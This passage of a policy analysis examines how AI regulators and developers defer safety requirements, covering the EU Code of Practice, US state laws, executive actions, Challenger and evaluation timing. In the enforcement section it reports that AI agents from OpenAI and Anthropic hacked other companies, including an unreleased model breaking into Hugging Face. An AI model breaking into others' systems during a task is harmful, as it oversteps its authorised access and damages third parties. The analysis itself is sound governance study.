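The Code allows for remediation plans. At least once a year, and sooner after a serious problem, a signatory must review how well it has followed its own framework. If the review points to future lapses, the signatory must write a plan to prevent them. The Code sets no deadline or interim measure for these plans. This is tolerable when the lapse is a late review or a missing record, because the separate rule against proceeding with unacceptable risk still applies.

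Signatories may also phase in security measures as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense early in training, when the model is of little use to a thief. A model less capable than one that anybody can already download is exempt from the security commitment.

### Fifteen extra days for the evidence

The developer must give the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. The developer may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Code divides the report's contents as follows.

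| Needed in the interim report | Can wait up to 15 business days |
|---|---|
| Why the developer considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins | Full test results and sample outputs |
| The conditions under which that reasoning would fail | Details of the safety and security measures |
| How it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision | Reports from outside evaluators |
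| Developments that change the wider risk, such as a new training technique | A full description of the model and its uses |

The AI Office may therefore receive the developer's conclusion three weeks before the evidence. This deferral is fairly mild, because the developer must already have finished the assessment and only the evidence arrives late. Under the Code, the developer should also give the reasons straight away, whereas the NRC took a year to write down why it had let Davis-Besse keep running.

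Still, customers can build products on a model in three weeks, and during that time the AI Office would have little to check the developer's argument against. A developer that has finished its tests could send the results with the interim report, even if the rest of the document needs editing.

The Code is stricter about deliberate changes to a model already on sale. A developer that gives its model powerful new tools, for example, must complete a new assessment and update the report before customers get the change. If the developer discovers that its earlier reasoning no longer holds, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report. Such a discovery seems at least as urgent, since customers are already using the model.

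### A year of leniency

The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission told signatories that if they did not implement the whole Code immediately, the AI Office would assume good faith and would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission's *General FAQ* says only that the AI Office will "not necessarily" consider these signatories to have broken their commitments.

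The FAQ gives the Code's cybersecurity measures as its example of something that might take time. These measures are understandably slow to build, but they include the protections for model weights, and a company can't recover weights that somebody has copied and published. The leniency had an end date, which is more than many remediation plans have, but it did not require companies to list their gaps or limit what they released in the meantime.

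The Commission gave up little by being lenient, because it had no power to fine anyone that year. In return it got signatures and a year of technical discussions with companies that could have refused to sign. It could probably have got the same cooperation by offering leniency on paperwork while asking for the main protections against theft at the start.

Developers have longer to bring older models into compliance. For models on the market before August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Many of those models will be obsolete by then, so for them the deferral will work much like a waiver. The later deadline also gives developers some reason to describe a new model as a version of an old one. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to document which of their models the rules already cover.

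### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents and access to a model, require safeguards, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It does not approve models before release, so it can stop a model only after the developer has decided to release it.

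The office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and says the office asked more than 30 recipients about safety, security and copyright.

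*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased. However, the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions.

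If the exemption does apply, the Act would apply most weakly to a model when its developer knows least about it. The Code's commitments on development would then matter more, although a company that breaks them might not be breaking the law.

### When the legislator grants itself an extension

The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Companies were to meet most of these duties from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

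The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies would have had to comply without knowing in detail what compliance required, and many would have spent money on the wrong things. By contrast, the US government's deadline for its own high-impact AI had no provision for extensions, and some agencies met it by relabeling some of their systems.

But the Omnibus gives every company the same 12 or 16 extra months, even those that were ready. It requires no interim measures, and the reason for the delay does not reduce the harm to a job applicant whom faulty software rejects in 2027. The original Act also largely exempts systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If that cut-off moves with the new dates, systems launched during the delay could stay exempt for years. A narrower extension could have delayed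 only the duties that depend on the missing standards, while still requiring companies to keep records and assign trained people to supervise the systems from the original date.

### What the American states require before release

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as built on the same template. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it.

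California also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Illinois requires a similar report before deployment, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*.

None of the three laws lets an official refuse a release because the model is too dangerous. Deploying a model without a report is illegal, but a developer with weak safeguards can meet this requirement by describing them accurately. Internal use doesn't require even a report beforehand. Large developers in California send the state's emergency office a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes a similar duty there. A company could therefore use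 a new model internally for weeks before either state learned about its risks.

The laws can still make a company's own conditions for release enforceable. California can fine a developer that releases a model before the safeguards its framework requires are working. The complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex relied on this provision. But each firm promise adds to a developer's legal risk, which gives it a reason to write vague ones. California also gives a large developer 30 days after materially changing its framework to publish the new version and explain the change. A company could apparently relax a safeguard, release the model the next day, and give its reasons a month later. Requiring publication before release would close this gap with almost no added burden.

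The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties, earns $1 million in about 18 hours. The EU's 3% equals about 11 days' revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit may well worry a large developer more than a fine from an American state.

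### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois generally allow 72 hours. The European Code has a range of deadlines for the first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
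- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

A breach probably has a shorter deadline than a death because a breach can spread, and other companies can protect themselves if they hear about it in time. The developer must then send a follow-up at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its end. It is sensible to defer the full explanation, since a developer often knows what happened long before it knows why, and a warning that had to wait for the investigation to finish would arrive too late to help.

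The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company would have nothing to report under that heading until someone had been hurt. The European deadline for reporting the same theft is five days after the company notices it.

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. A company with poor monitoring learns of fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. No reporting deadline can make up for a lack of monitoring, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face.

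### The release ban that New York dropped

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by prohibiting large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as a biological weapon. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

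Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it. The new text followed California's law and dropped the ban and the larger fines. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the original bill. Hochul said the new text set a common benchmark for the two states while the federal government lagged behind. California had a similar dispute a year earlier, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a comparable ban.

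The wording was open to reasonable objections. A developer can't foresee everything customers will do with a model, and it would have learned what "unreasonable" meant only from a court ruling. Two states with different tests might also have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

On the other hand, courts have long applied standards of reasonable care to cars, drugs and bridges, and engineers have managed to work under them. The ban would not have required developers to get permission before a release. They would have judged their own models, as they do under the European Code, but a court could have disagreed. New York could have made the test more predictable by presuming a release to be reasonable if an independent evaluator had first confirmed the safeguards. Dropping the ban made New York's law consistent with California's, but it left New York with rules mainly about what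 developers must disclose.

### What an Illinois audit can do

California and New York rely largely on what developers say about themselves. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent firm. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The audits start in January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, so for the first year no independent audit will check what developers report. This delay is defensible if the auditors need time to learn the work. But a postponed check may not start on time, as the Pentagon's suspension of outside assessments in July shows.

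If an auditor discovers in 2028 that the misuse monitoring promised in a developer's framework was switched off for four months, outsiders should learn of the gap, because Illinois law has rules for reporting and publishing audit results. The state's attorney general could then seek a fine of up to $1 million. No one else can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor cannot take the model off the market, and a finding does not automatically suspend sales.

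The prospect of publication may be enough to get most gaps fixed. Defence contractors seem to have become more careful about their scores as outside assessment approached, and AI developers may react the same way. But an annual audit may not find a problem until 11 months after it began, and it checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote, so the auditor has no grounds to object if the developer promised too little.

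Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have essentially created a national framework. This is probably true of disclosure, since a report published in California is available everywhere.

### Voluntary review in Washington

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with cybersecurity. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), it sets up classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency, and a period for the government to review a model before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the framework for the government's contacts with developers is voluntary and that agencies had until 1 August to design it. The Washington Examiner's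 opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* says the order explicitly rejects a licensing system for AI development.

In practice the government may be doing something closer to licensing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, the United States has a stronger check on releases than any of its statutes provide. But because the criteria are unspecified, developers can't prepare to meet them and the public can't inspect them. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether an official was holding back a dangerous model or a safe one from a company that had annoyed the White House.

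The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, has even less legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

- internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, during both training and deployment
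- an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the work, and again to see that someone fixes the problems

The accord mentions fixing problems twice, but Mascellino's account includes no deadline for the fixes and no rule about whether a model may keep running in the meantime. The defence contractors' old plans of action also had no time limit. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The fourth layer could be useful because a board committee that receives an auditor's findings directly can't claim to be unaware of them.

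### Who would have the power to block a model

Several proposals would go further, and they differ mostly in what happens when nobody has yet shown whether a model is safe.

In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that would require the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The institute points out that the requirement's effectiveness depends on CAISI's capacity. Suppose five developers each release four models in a year and CAISI can test 12. The other eight would reach the public without a finished evaluation, even though every developer had complied with the rule.

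A deadline for the government is still worth having, because an understaffed office could otherwise delay a harmless model for a year. A fairer version might let CAISI extend the deadline once if early tests showed a specific danger in the model.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that the bill would impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 90-day delay could therefore bring a fine of up to $22.5 million for one violation, compared with a single payment of up to $1 million in California. A daily fine suits a missed deadline because finishing the work a week sooner saves the company money.

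Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each frontier developer. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than legislation already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

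A court test would prevent an administration from stopping a release on criteria it refused to explain. But it is very hard to show that harm is "imminent" from a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. If monitoring misses six serious attacks a month when it should miss one, the gap is large, but a judge might reasonably decline to call it an imminent catastrophe. The government would also need proof, much as the NRC thought it needed proof of a leak at Davis-Besse, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. A better test might let the government block a release temporarily if the developer has not shown that its required safeguards work, and reserve the higher standard for a permanent ban.

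Amodei outlined a broader law in November, based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The law would let the government block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period comes closer than anything else proposed in Washington to a gate on internal use, which the state laws hardly address. The dates are easy to check, but "much stronger" is hard to define, and a company might avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps. Congress could have the wait end after 90 days or when the required evaluations are complete, whichever is later.

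### Do strict rules protect the largest companies?

When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The concern has some basis. A $2 million audit takes 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. Requiring safeguards before release can hurt a newcomer more than the cost of the audit does, because the newcomer must build them before it has sold anything, while an established company can pay for them from existing sales.

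The usual reply is that the strictest rules apply to very few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, the states reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the European Code allows small developers simpler reports. None of these rules would hinder a student building a chatbot. Amodei's waiting period would probably burden the leading company most, so it is unlikely to protect that company's lead.

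This answers the objection about costs better than the one about influence. Companies that help write a rule tend to favour safeguards they already have, and a rule that names one company's method can exclude a cheaper one that works as well. Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying a result, such as the share of staged attacks that monitoring must catch, and letting each developer choose how to achieve it.

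The revenue threshold has a different weakness. It measures what a company can afford, and a well-funded laboratory with no sales could train a very dangerous model while staying below it. In effect, the states defer most of the safety duties they impose until a developer's revenue passes the threshold. The Pentagon's contractor rules suggest an alternative, since they require even the smallest contractors to meet a short list of basic requirements in full.

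### The duties and their deadlines

| Duty | When it is due | Is late compliance allowed? | Consequence of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: decide that the risks are acceptable | Before proceeding with development, sale or use | No | The developer must hold back or restrict the model as necessary; under the AI Act, the AI Office can require safeguards, request a recall or impose a fine |
| EU Code: confirm the safety framework | Two weeks before sale, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission | No | Possible action under the AI Act |
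| EU Code: deliver the full model report | By the day of release | Yes, by up to 15 business days, with an interim report and good faith | Possible action under the AI Act |
| EU Code: first report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | Only in exceptional circumstances | Possible action under the AI Act |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Legislators have already postponed them | None for most of these duties until then |
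| California: transparency report | By the moment of deployment | No | Fine of up to $1 million |
| California: explain a material change to the framework | Within 30 days after the change | The 30 days already allow it to follow a release | Fine of up to $1 million |
| California: incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No | Fine of up to $1 million |
| New York and Illinois: incident report | Generally 72 hours, from January 2027 | No | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
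| Illinois: independent audit | Every year from January 2028 | The law already defers the first audits by a year | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409: government review | Before release | Participation is voluntary | No formal penalty, though the administration reportedly prevents some releases |
| White House Accord: fix the problems that auditors find | No date | Yes, in effect | None in law |

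## What the cases share and six tests for refusing deferral

The seven cases involve different harms, from a stolen drawing to a reactor meltdown, but in each, somebody had to decide which requirements could wait, for how long, and on whose assurance.

| Case | What may wait | How long | Who approves | Who checks closeout | If the deadline passes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence cybersecurity | Minor gaps, nearly all worth one point | 180 days | The regulation sets the terms in advance | At Level 2, now mostly the firm itself | The firm's conditional status expires | The Pentagon suspended outside assessments in July 2026 |
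| Nuclear power | Repairs, usually where a backup works | Mostly hours or days | The operating licence sets the terms in advance | The operator, under NRC oversight | The plant shuts down | Plants often shut down on time, but Davis-Besse put off an inspection and ran with a hidden hole |
| Drug approval | Proof that the drug helps patients | Years | The FDA | The FDA | The FDA may start to withdraw the drug | Many trials ran late; since 2022 the FDA can require a trial to start before approval |
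| US government use of AI | Seven safeguards, for systems already running | One year, with no extension | The White House budget office | The agency itself | The agency must switch the system off | Agencies stopped some systems, relabelled others and left some running |
| Anthropic | Dated safety goals | Until a target date that the company can move | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company must discuss the miss in a report | It dropped its commitment to pause, then paused several times by choice |
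| OpenAI | Nothing, on paper, once a safeguard applies | Not applicable | The chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI | Not applicable | It read one rule narrowly, then delayed important work six months later |
| Laws on frontier AI | Mostly evidence and explanations | 15 business days in Europe, 30 days in California | The law or code, and sometimes the EU's AI Office | Regulators, after release | Possible fines, and in Europe a possible recall | New York dropped its release ban and the EU postponed other duties |

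The cases differ in too many ways to prove which arrangement works best, but whether permission expires automatically seems to matter. Under the Pentagon's contracting rule in the Federal Register (2025), a firm's conditional status lapses without anyone having to end it, whereas the FDA had to argue for years to get Makena off the market.

Independent checks are also rarer than one would expect from the formal rules. Defence contractors, federal agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI now largely decide for themselves whether they have done what they promised.

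### Six questions to ask of a remediation plan

Before accepting a plan, a regulator, customer or manager could ask:

1. Can anyone undo the harm that happens during the gap? A contractor can lock its idle screens next month and probably lose little, but nobody can call back model weights that a thief has published.
2. Does the decision to proceed depend on what the requirement would reveal? The NRC let Davis-Besse keep running without the inspection that would have found the hole.
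3. Do other safeguards rely on it? The Pentagon will not defer a Level 3 firm's security operations centre, which limits the damage from other gaps.
4. Is there a tested interim measure? A plant that loses one containment spray train has another that already works, whereas running Davis-Besse slightly cooler probably did little to make it safer.
5. Can someone independent check the closeout? Defence contractors vouched for themselves for years, and did badly when outsiders looked.
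6. What does waiting cost? Early access to cancer drugs probably prolonged many patients' lives, while a late software launch mostly costs money.

A bad answer to either of the first two questions is normally enough to refuse deferral. For the first, the harm must also be serious, because even minor lapses, such as failing to log a factory visit, can't strictly be undone. The second counts against deferral only if some plausible result would change the decision. An evaluation that could not affect a release can take place after it, but a company that would ignore the result should have to explain why.

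The other four are matters of degree. If several safeguards rely on a requirement, deferring it weakens all of them, so the approver should count the combined risk. The organisation can often fix a poor answer to the fourth or fifth question by testing its interim measure or hiring an outside checker, and then ask the question again.

The downsides of waiting normally count alongside the other factors. They can override the first two answers only when waiting does serious, irreversible harm, as it did to patients waiting for the early HIV drugs. Without this exception, the tests would have blocked accelerated approval altogether, which would have been a mistake.

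### The value of keeping options open

The exception follows from the economic argument behind the first two tests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land. A government that preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, but if it builds now, it cannot get the wilderness back. If the government might learn more about the land's value in the meantime, preservation has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out. This is true even if the government is not averse to risk.

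Suppose a developer can release a model today or test it for 90 days first. A safe model would bring $10 million in benefits during those 90 days and $40 million afterwards. The model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would do $300 million of harm.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release today, untested | $50 million | −$300 million | $15 million |
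| Wait 90 days without testing, then release | $40 million | −$300 million | $6 million |
| Test for 90 days, then release only if safe | $40 million | $0 | $36 million |

Releasing today looks better than never releasing, but testing first is worth $21 million more than releasing today. What the developer learns by waiting is worth $30 million, which economists call the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the net gain from waiting, which is $21 million here because the delay itself loses $9 million.

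The OECD gives three conditions for a quasi-option value: uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn. The example changes a lot if one is missing. If the developer could recall a dangerous model after only $20 million of harm, releasing it at once would be worth $43 million, and the developer could test it afterward. Waiting without learning is the worst of the three choices in the table. Anthropic's 14-day wait is open to this criticism because it can end before the tests do.

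With these numbers, the test only needs to catch more than 30% of dangerous models to make waiting worthwhile, assuming it never fails a safe one.

For a patient with a fatal disease, most of the benefit may come early. If $40 million of the $50 million came within the first 90 days, testing first would be worth only $9 million, and immediate release would be better. Either choice would then involve a permanent loss, so keeping the option to release later would be worth much less.

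### Why a promise weakens once permission is granted

The calculation assumes that the developer would act on a bad result whenever it arrived. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives a reason to doubt this.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build, and the government puts up the dams. This can happen even if the government is neither weak nor short-sighted, because by the time it decides, building the dams is the better choice.

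The error lies in what the government can take into account on that day:

full effect of a policy = its effect on later events + its effect on what people did earlier because they expected it

Once the houses are built, the second part is in the past, and an official choosing the best action from then on will ignore it. Kydland and Prescott recommend choosing a rule in advance and sticking to it, which here means a law against building on the flood plain. The problem can arise even if people don't predict the government perfectly.

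A released model is much like the houses. Suppose that at the 90-day deadline, withdrawing it would cost customers $30 million, while another 90 days of weak monitoring would cause $20 million in expected harm. A sensible regulator would grant the extension, and a developer that foresees this has less reason to finish on time. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes how the public comes to discount such announcements as "cheap talk".

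This strengthens the second test, because a developer that learns of a danger only after release may not act on it.

A firm rule can also do harm. In the flood example, a government that never pays for dams will sometimes abandon people who had no reason to expect a flood. For requirements that can wait, automatic expiry is a reasonable compromise. The organisation gets its 90 days, and if the work is unfinished, permission ends without anyone having to decide again. This works only if the organisation cannot change the rule before the 90 days are up, which is difficult to guarantee when a company sets its own deadlines.

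### Six waivers before Challenger

People can also get used to a gap. The joints in the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters relied on pairs of rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed. Gas had eaten 0.171 inches into it, nearly twice the maximum an earlier analysis had predicted, and had begun to erode the backup ring.

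According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, responded by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle. By NASA's definition, this blocked launches until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight. But Mulloy could waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. He told the commission that a constraint meant checking before each flight that the latest damage was still within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

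In December the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, asked NASA to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. The engineer who drafted the request told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called a mistake. Challenger broke apart five days after the problem was recorded as closed, killing all seven people on board.

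The joint that failed connected two segments of the booster, but the constraint seems to have covered only the nozzle joints. Both kinds used O-rings, and Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the analysis had been wrong about one, engineers should have doubted it for the other. Enforcing the constraint would at least have kept Challenger on the ground while they investigated.

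The interim measure may have made things worse. NASA raised the air pressure in a leak test to check more reliably that the first ring could seal, but the air blew holes in a protective putty, which gave hot gas a path to the ring. The share of flights with nozzle joint problems rose from 12% to 56% after NASA doubled the test pressure for those joints, and to 88% after it doubled the pressure again. This is a strong reason to ask whether anyone has tested an interim measure, and for what.

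The commission thought NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time". The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes part of this account in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, where she found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. Each time damage appeared, engineers first treated it as a heightened risk, then analysed it, found what looked like a local cause, and classed it as acceptable. Many flights came back with no damage, and the limit on acceptable damage moved a little at a time. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

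If Vaughan is right, replacing careless managers would not have been enough, because careful people following procedure can make the same mistakes. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after foam struck its wing. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the investigators' report, to which Vaughan contributed, echoed the findings on Challenger.

Challenger is famous partly because it ended so badly, and many organisations probably renew deferrals for years without an accident. But the earlier flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. All four with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three incidents in 20 warmer flights, and the managers had not made that comparison when they approved a launch in near-freezing weather. A modest protection would be to bar the person who grants a deferral from renewing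 it. Any request to renew would go to someone more senior, with the number of earlier extensions written at the top.

### Requirements too vague to miss

Mulloy had a written constraint to waive, but many AI companies have not defined their future safeguards precisely enough for anyone to say that one is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

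| What a framework should set out in advance | Best score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures | 74% (Amazon) | Two companies scored 0% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 40% (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | 10% to 30% |
| A numerical pass mark for those safeguards | 10% | None higher |
| Measures against loss of control of a model | 30% (OpenAI) | Median of 6% |
| A commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) | 25% or less for most |

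Security probably does best because companies can borrow from decades of ordinary computer security. The 10% for numerical pass marks seems slightly harsh on xAI, which does set one for biology and chemistry questions. Otherwise, the finding means that closeouts will be hard to check. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often promise to "develop" safeguards without specifying them. This in effect defers the requirement itself, because without a written standard nobody can show that a company is late in meeting it.

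The scores measure documents, so a company with good practices and a thin framework would score badly. They also cover an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced, and the assessors' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. Companies have a fair reason for some of the vagueness, because nobody knows which safeguards will work best on models that do not exist yet. But they could commit to a result and leave the method open. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so this uncertainty explains only part of the low scores.

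### The case for fewer gates

Strict requirements have not lasted well in the seven cases. Federal agencies relabelled systems, the Pentagon suspended its outside assessments, and Anthropic and New York gave up their strictest rules. Three strict requirements that last may therefore prevent more harm than thirty that do not.

The number of gates matters. If each requirement has an independent 5% chance of being unfinished on launch day for some harmless reason, five gates would hold up about 23% of launches unnecessarily, and 30 gates would hold up about 79%. Staff who see most launches stall over trivial items will look for a way around all the gates, including the important ones. Choosing the wrong gates is also a danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting on AI risks too early can entrench measures that do not work, though waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed.

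This is a good argument for keeping the list short, but a weaker one for being lenient about the items on it. The Pentagon suspended its expensive outside check but kept its list of controls that may never be deferred. Nuclear time limits have survived for decades, probably in part because most of them allow time for a repair. A shorter list might not have saved Anthropic's commitment, because the company mainly objected to pausing while its rivals carried on.

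A short list also lets its author keep only the gates that the organisation already passes. Publishing a reason for each choice would make this harder. The Pentagon gave no reason for its rule on visitor logs, so contractors who think the rule is pointless and officials who want to defend it have no stated rationale to argue over.

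## Evaluations: which tests must be finished before a model is used

An evaluation can protect people only by changing what a developer does next, such as adding a safeguard or holding the model back. A developer that postpones an evaluation is deferring an inspection, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse.

The six tests give different answers for different kinds of evaluation.

| Evaluation | Serious, lasting harm in the gap? | Could the result change the decision? | Do safeguards rely on it? | Interim measure | Can an outsider check it? | Cost of waiting |
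|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Nearly all | Assume the model has the ability | Yes, with access | Days or weeks |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes | Yes | The ones under test | Vetted users only | Yes, by repeating the attacks | Days or weeks |
| Alignment | Yes | Yes | Monitoring | A few staff on isolated systems | Only with deep access | Weeks |
| Outside testing | Yes | Yes, if it ends in time | Some | A small release | It is the outside check | About four weeks |
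| Long-term effects on users | Sometimes | Mostly after release | Few | Usage limits | Yes | Months or years |
| Written report | Rarely | The main reasoning could | None directly | A short early version | Yes | Hours or days |

A developer could schedule the work accordingly.

| Evaluation | What to finish, and when | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Short tests before further training, full tests before wide internal use | Slow laboratory studies, if the developer assumes the worst meanwhile |
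| Strength of safeguards | A set round of attacks before the people they should stop get access | New attacks for as long as the model is in use |
| Alignment | Basic tests before any ordinary internal use, full tests before wide internal use or release | Study of rare failures in real use |
| Outside testing | Before wide release, if the model may have crossed a threshold | Tests of minor updates |
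| Long-term effects on users | Start the study before wide release | The results |
| Written report | Main reasoning and results before release | Details, within two weeks |

### Dangerous abilities

Tests of dangerous abilities come first because the choice of other safeguards depends on them, and some belong before further training.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers who are behind the leaders, shows how this could work. Before training a leading model further, the developer argues in writing that the next round of training will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the matching safeguards. An outside reviewer must approve the argument. The developer repeats its full tests at least every six months, and whenever a model has used four times as much effective computing power as the last one tested. If it cannot confirm within four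 weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development. METR cautions that these measures may not be enough for the most advanced developers.

The quality of a test matters as much as its timing. Of the twelve company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine set the timing or frequency of evaluations, but only seven cover how to draw out a model's full abilities. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how refusals can lower a test score. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the experts' 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%.

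Some studies, such as experiments on whether a model helps people do real laboratory work, take too long to finish before release. OpenAI treats Astra as High for biology because it passed the warning level on three of four shorter tests, and may revise that rating after further laboratory studies. Deferring those studies is sound because the stricter safeguards apply while the work continues. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something similar in 2025, when they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

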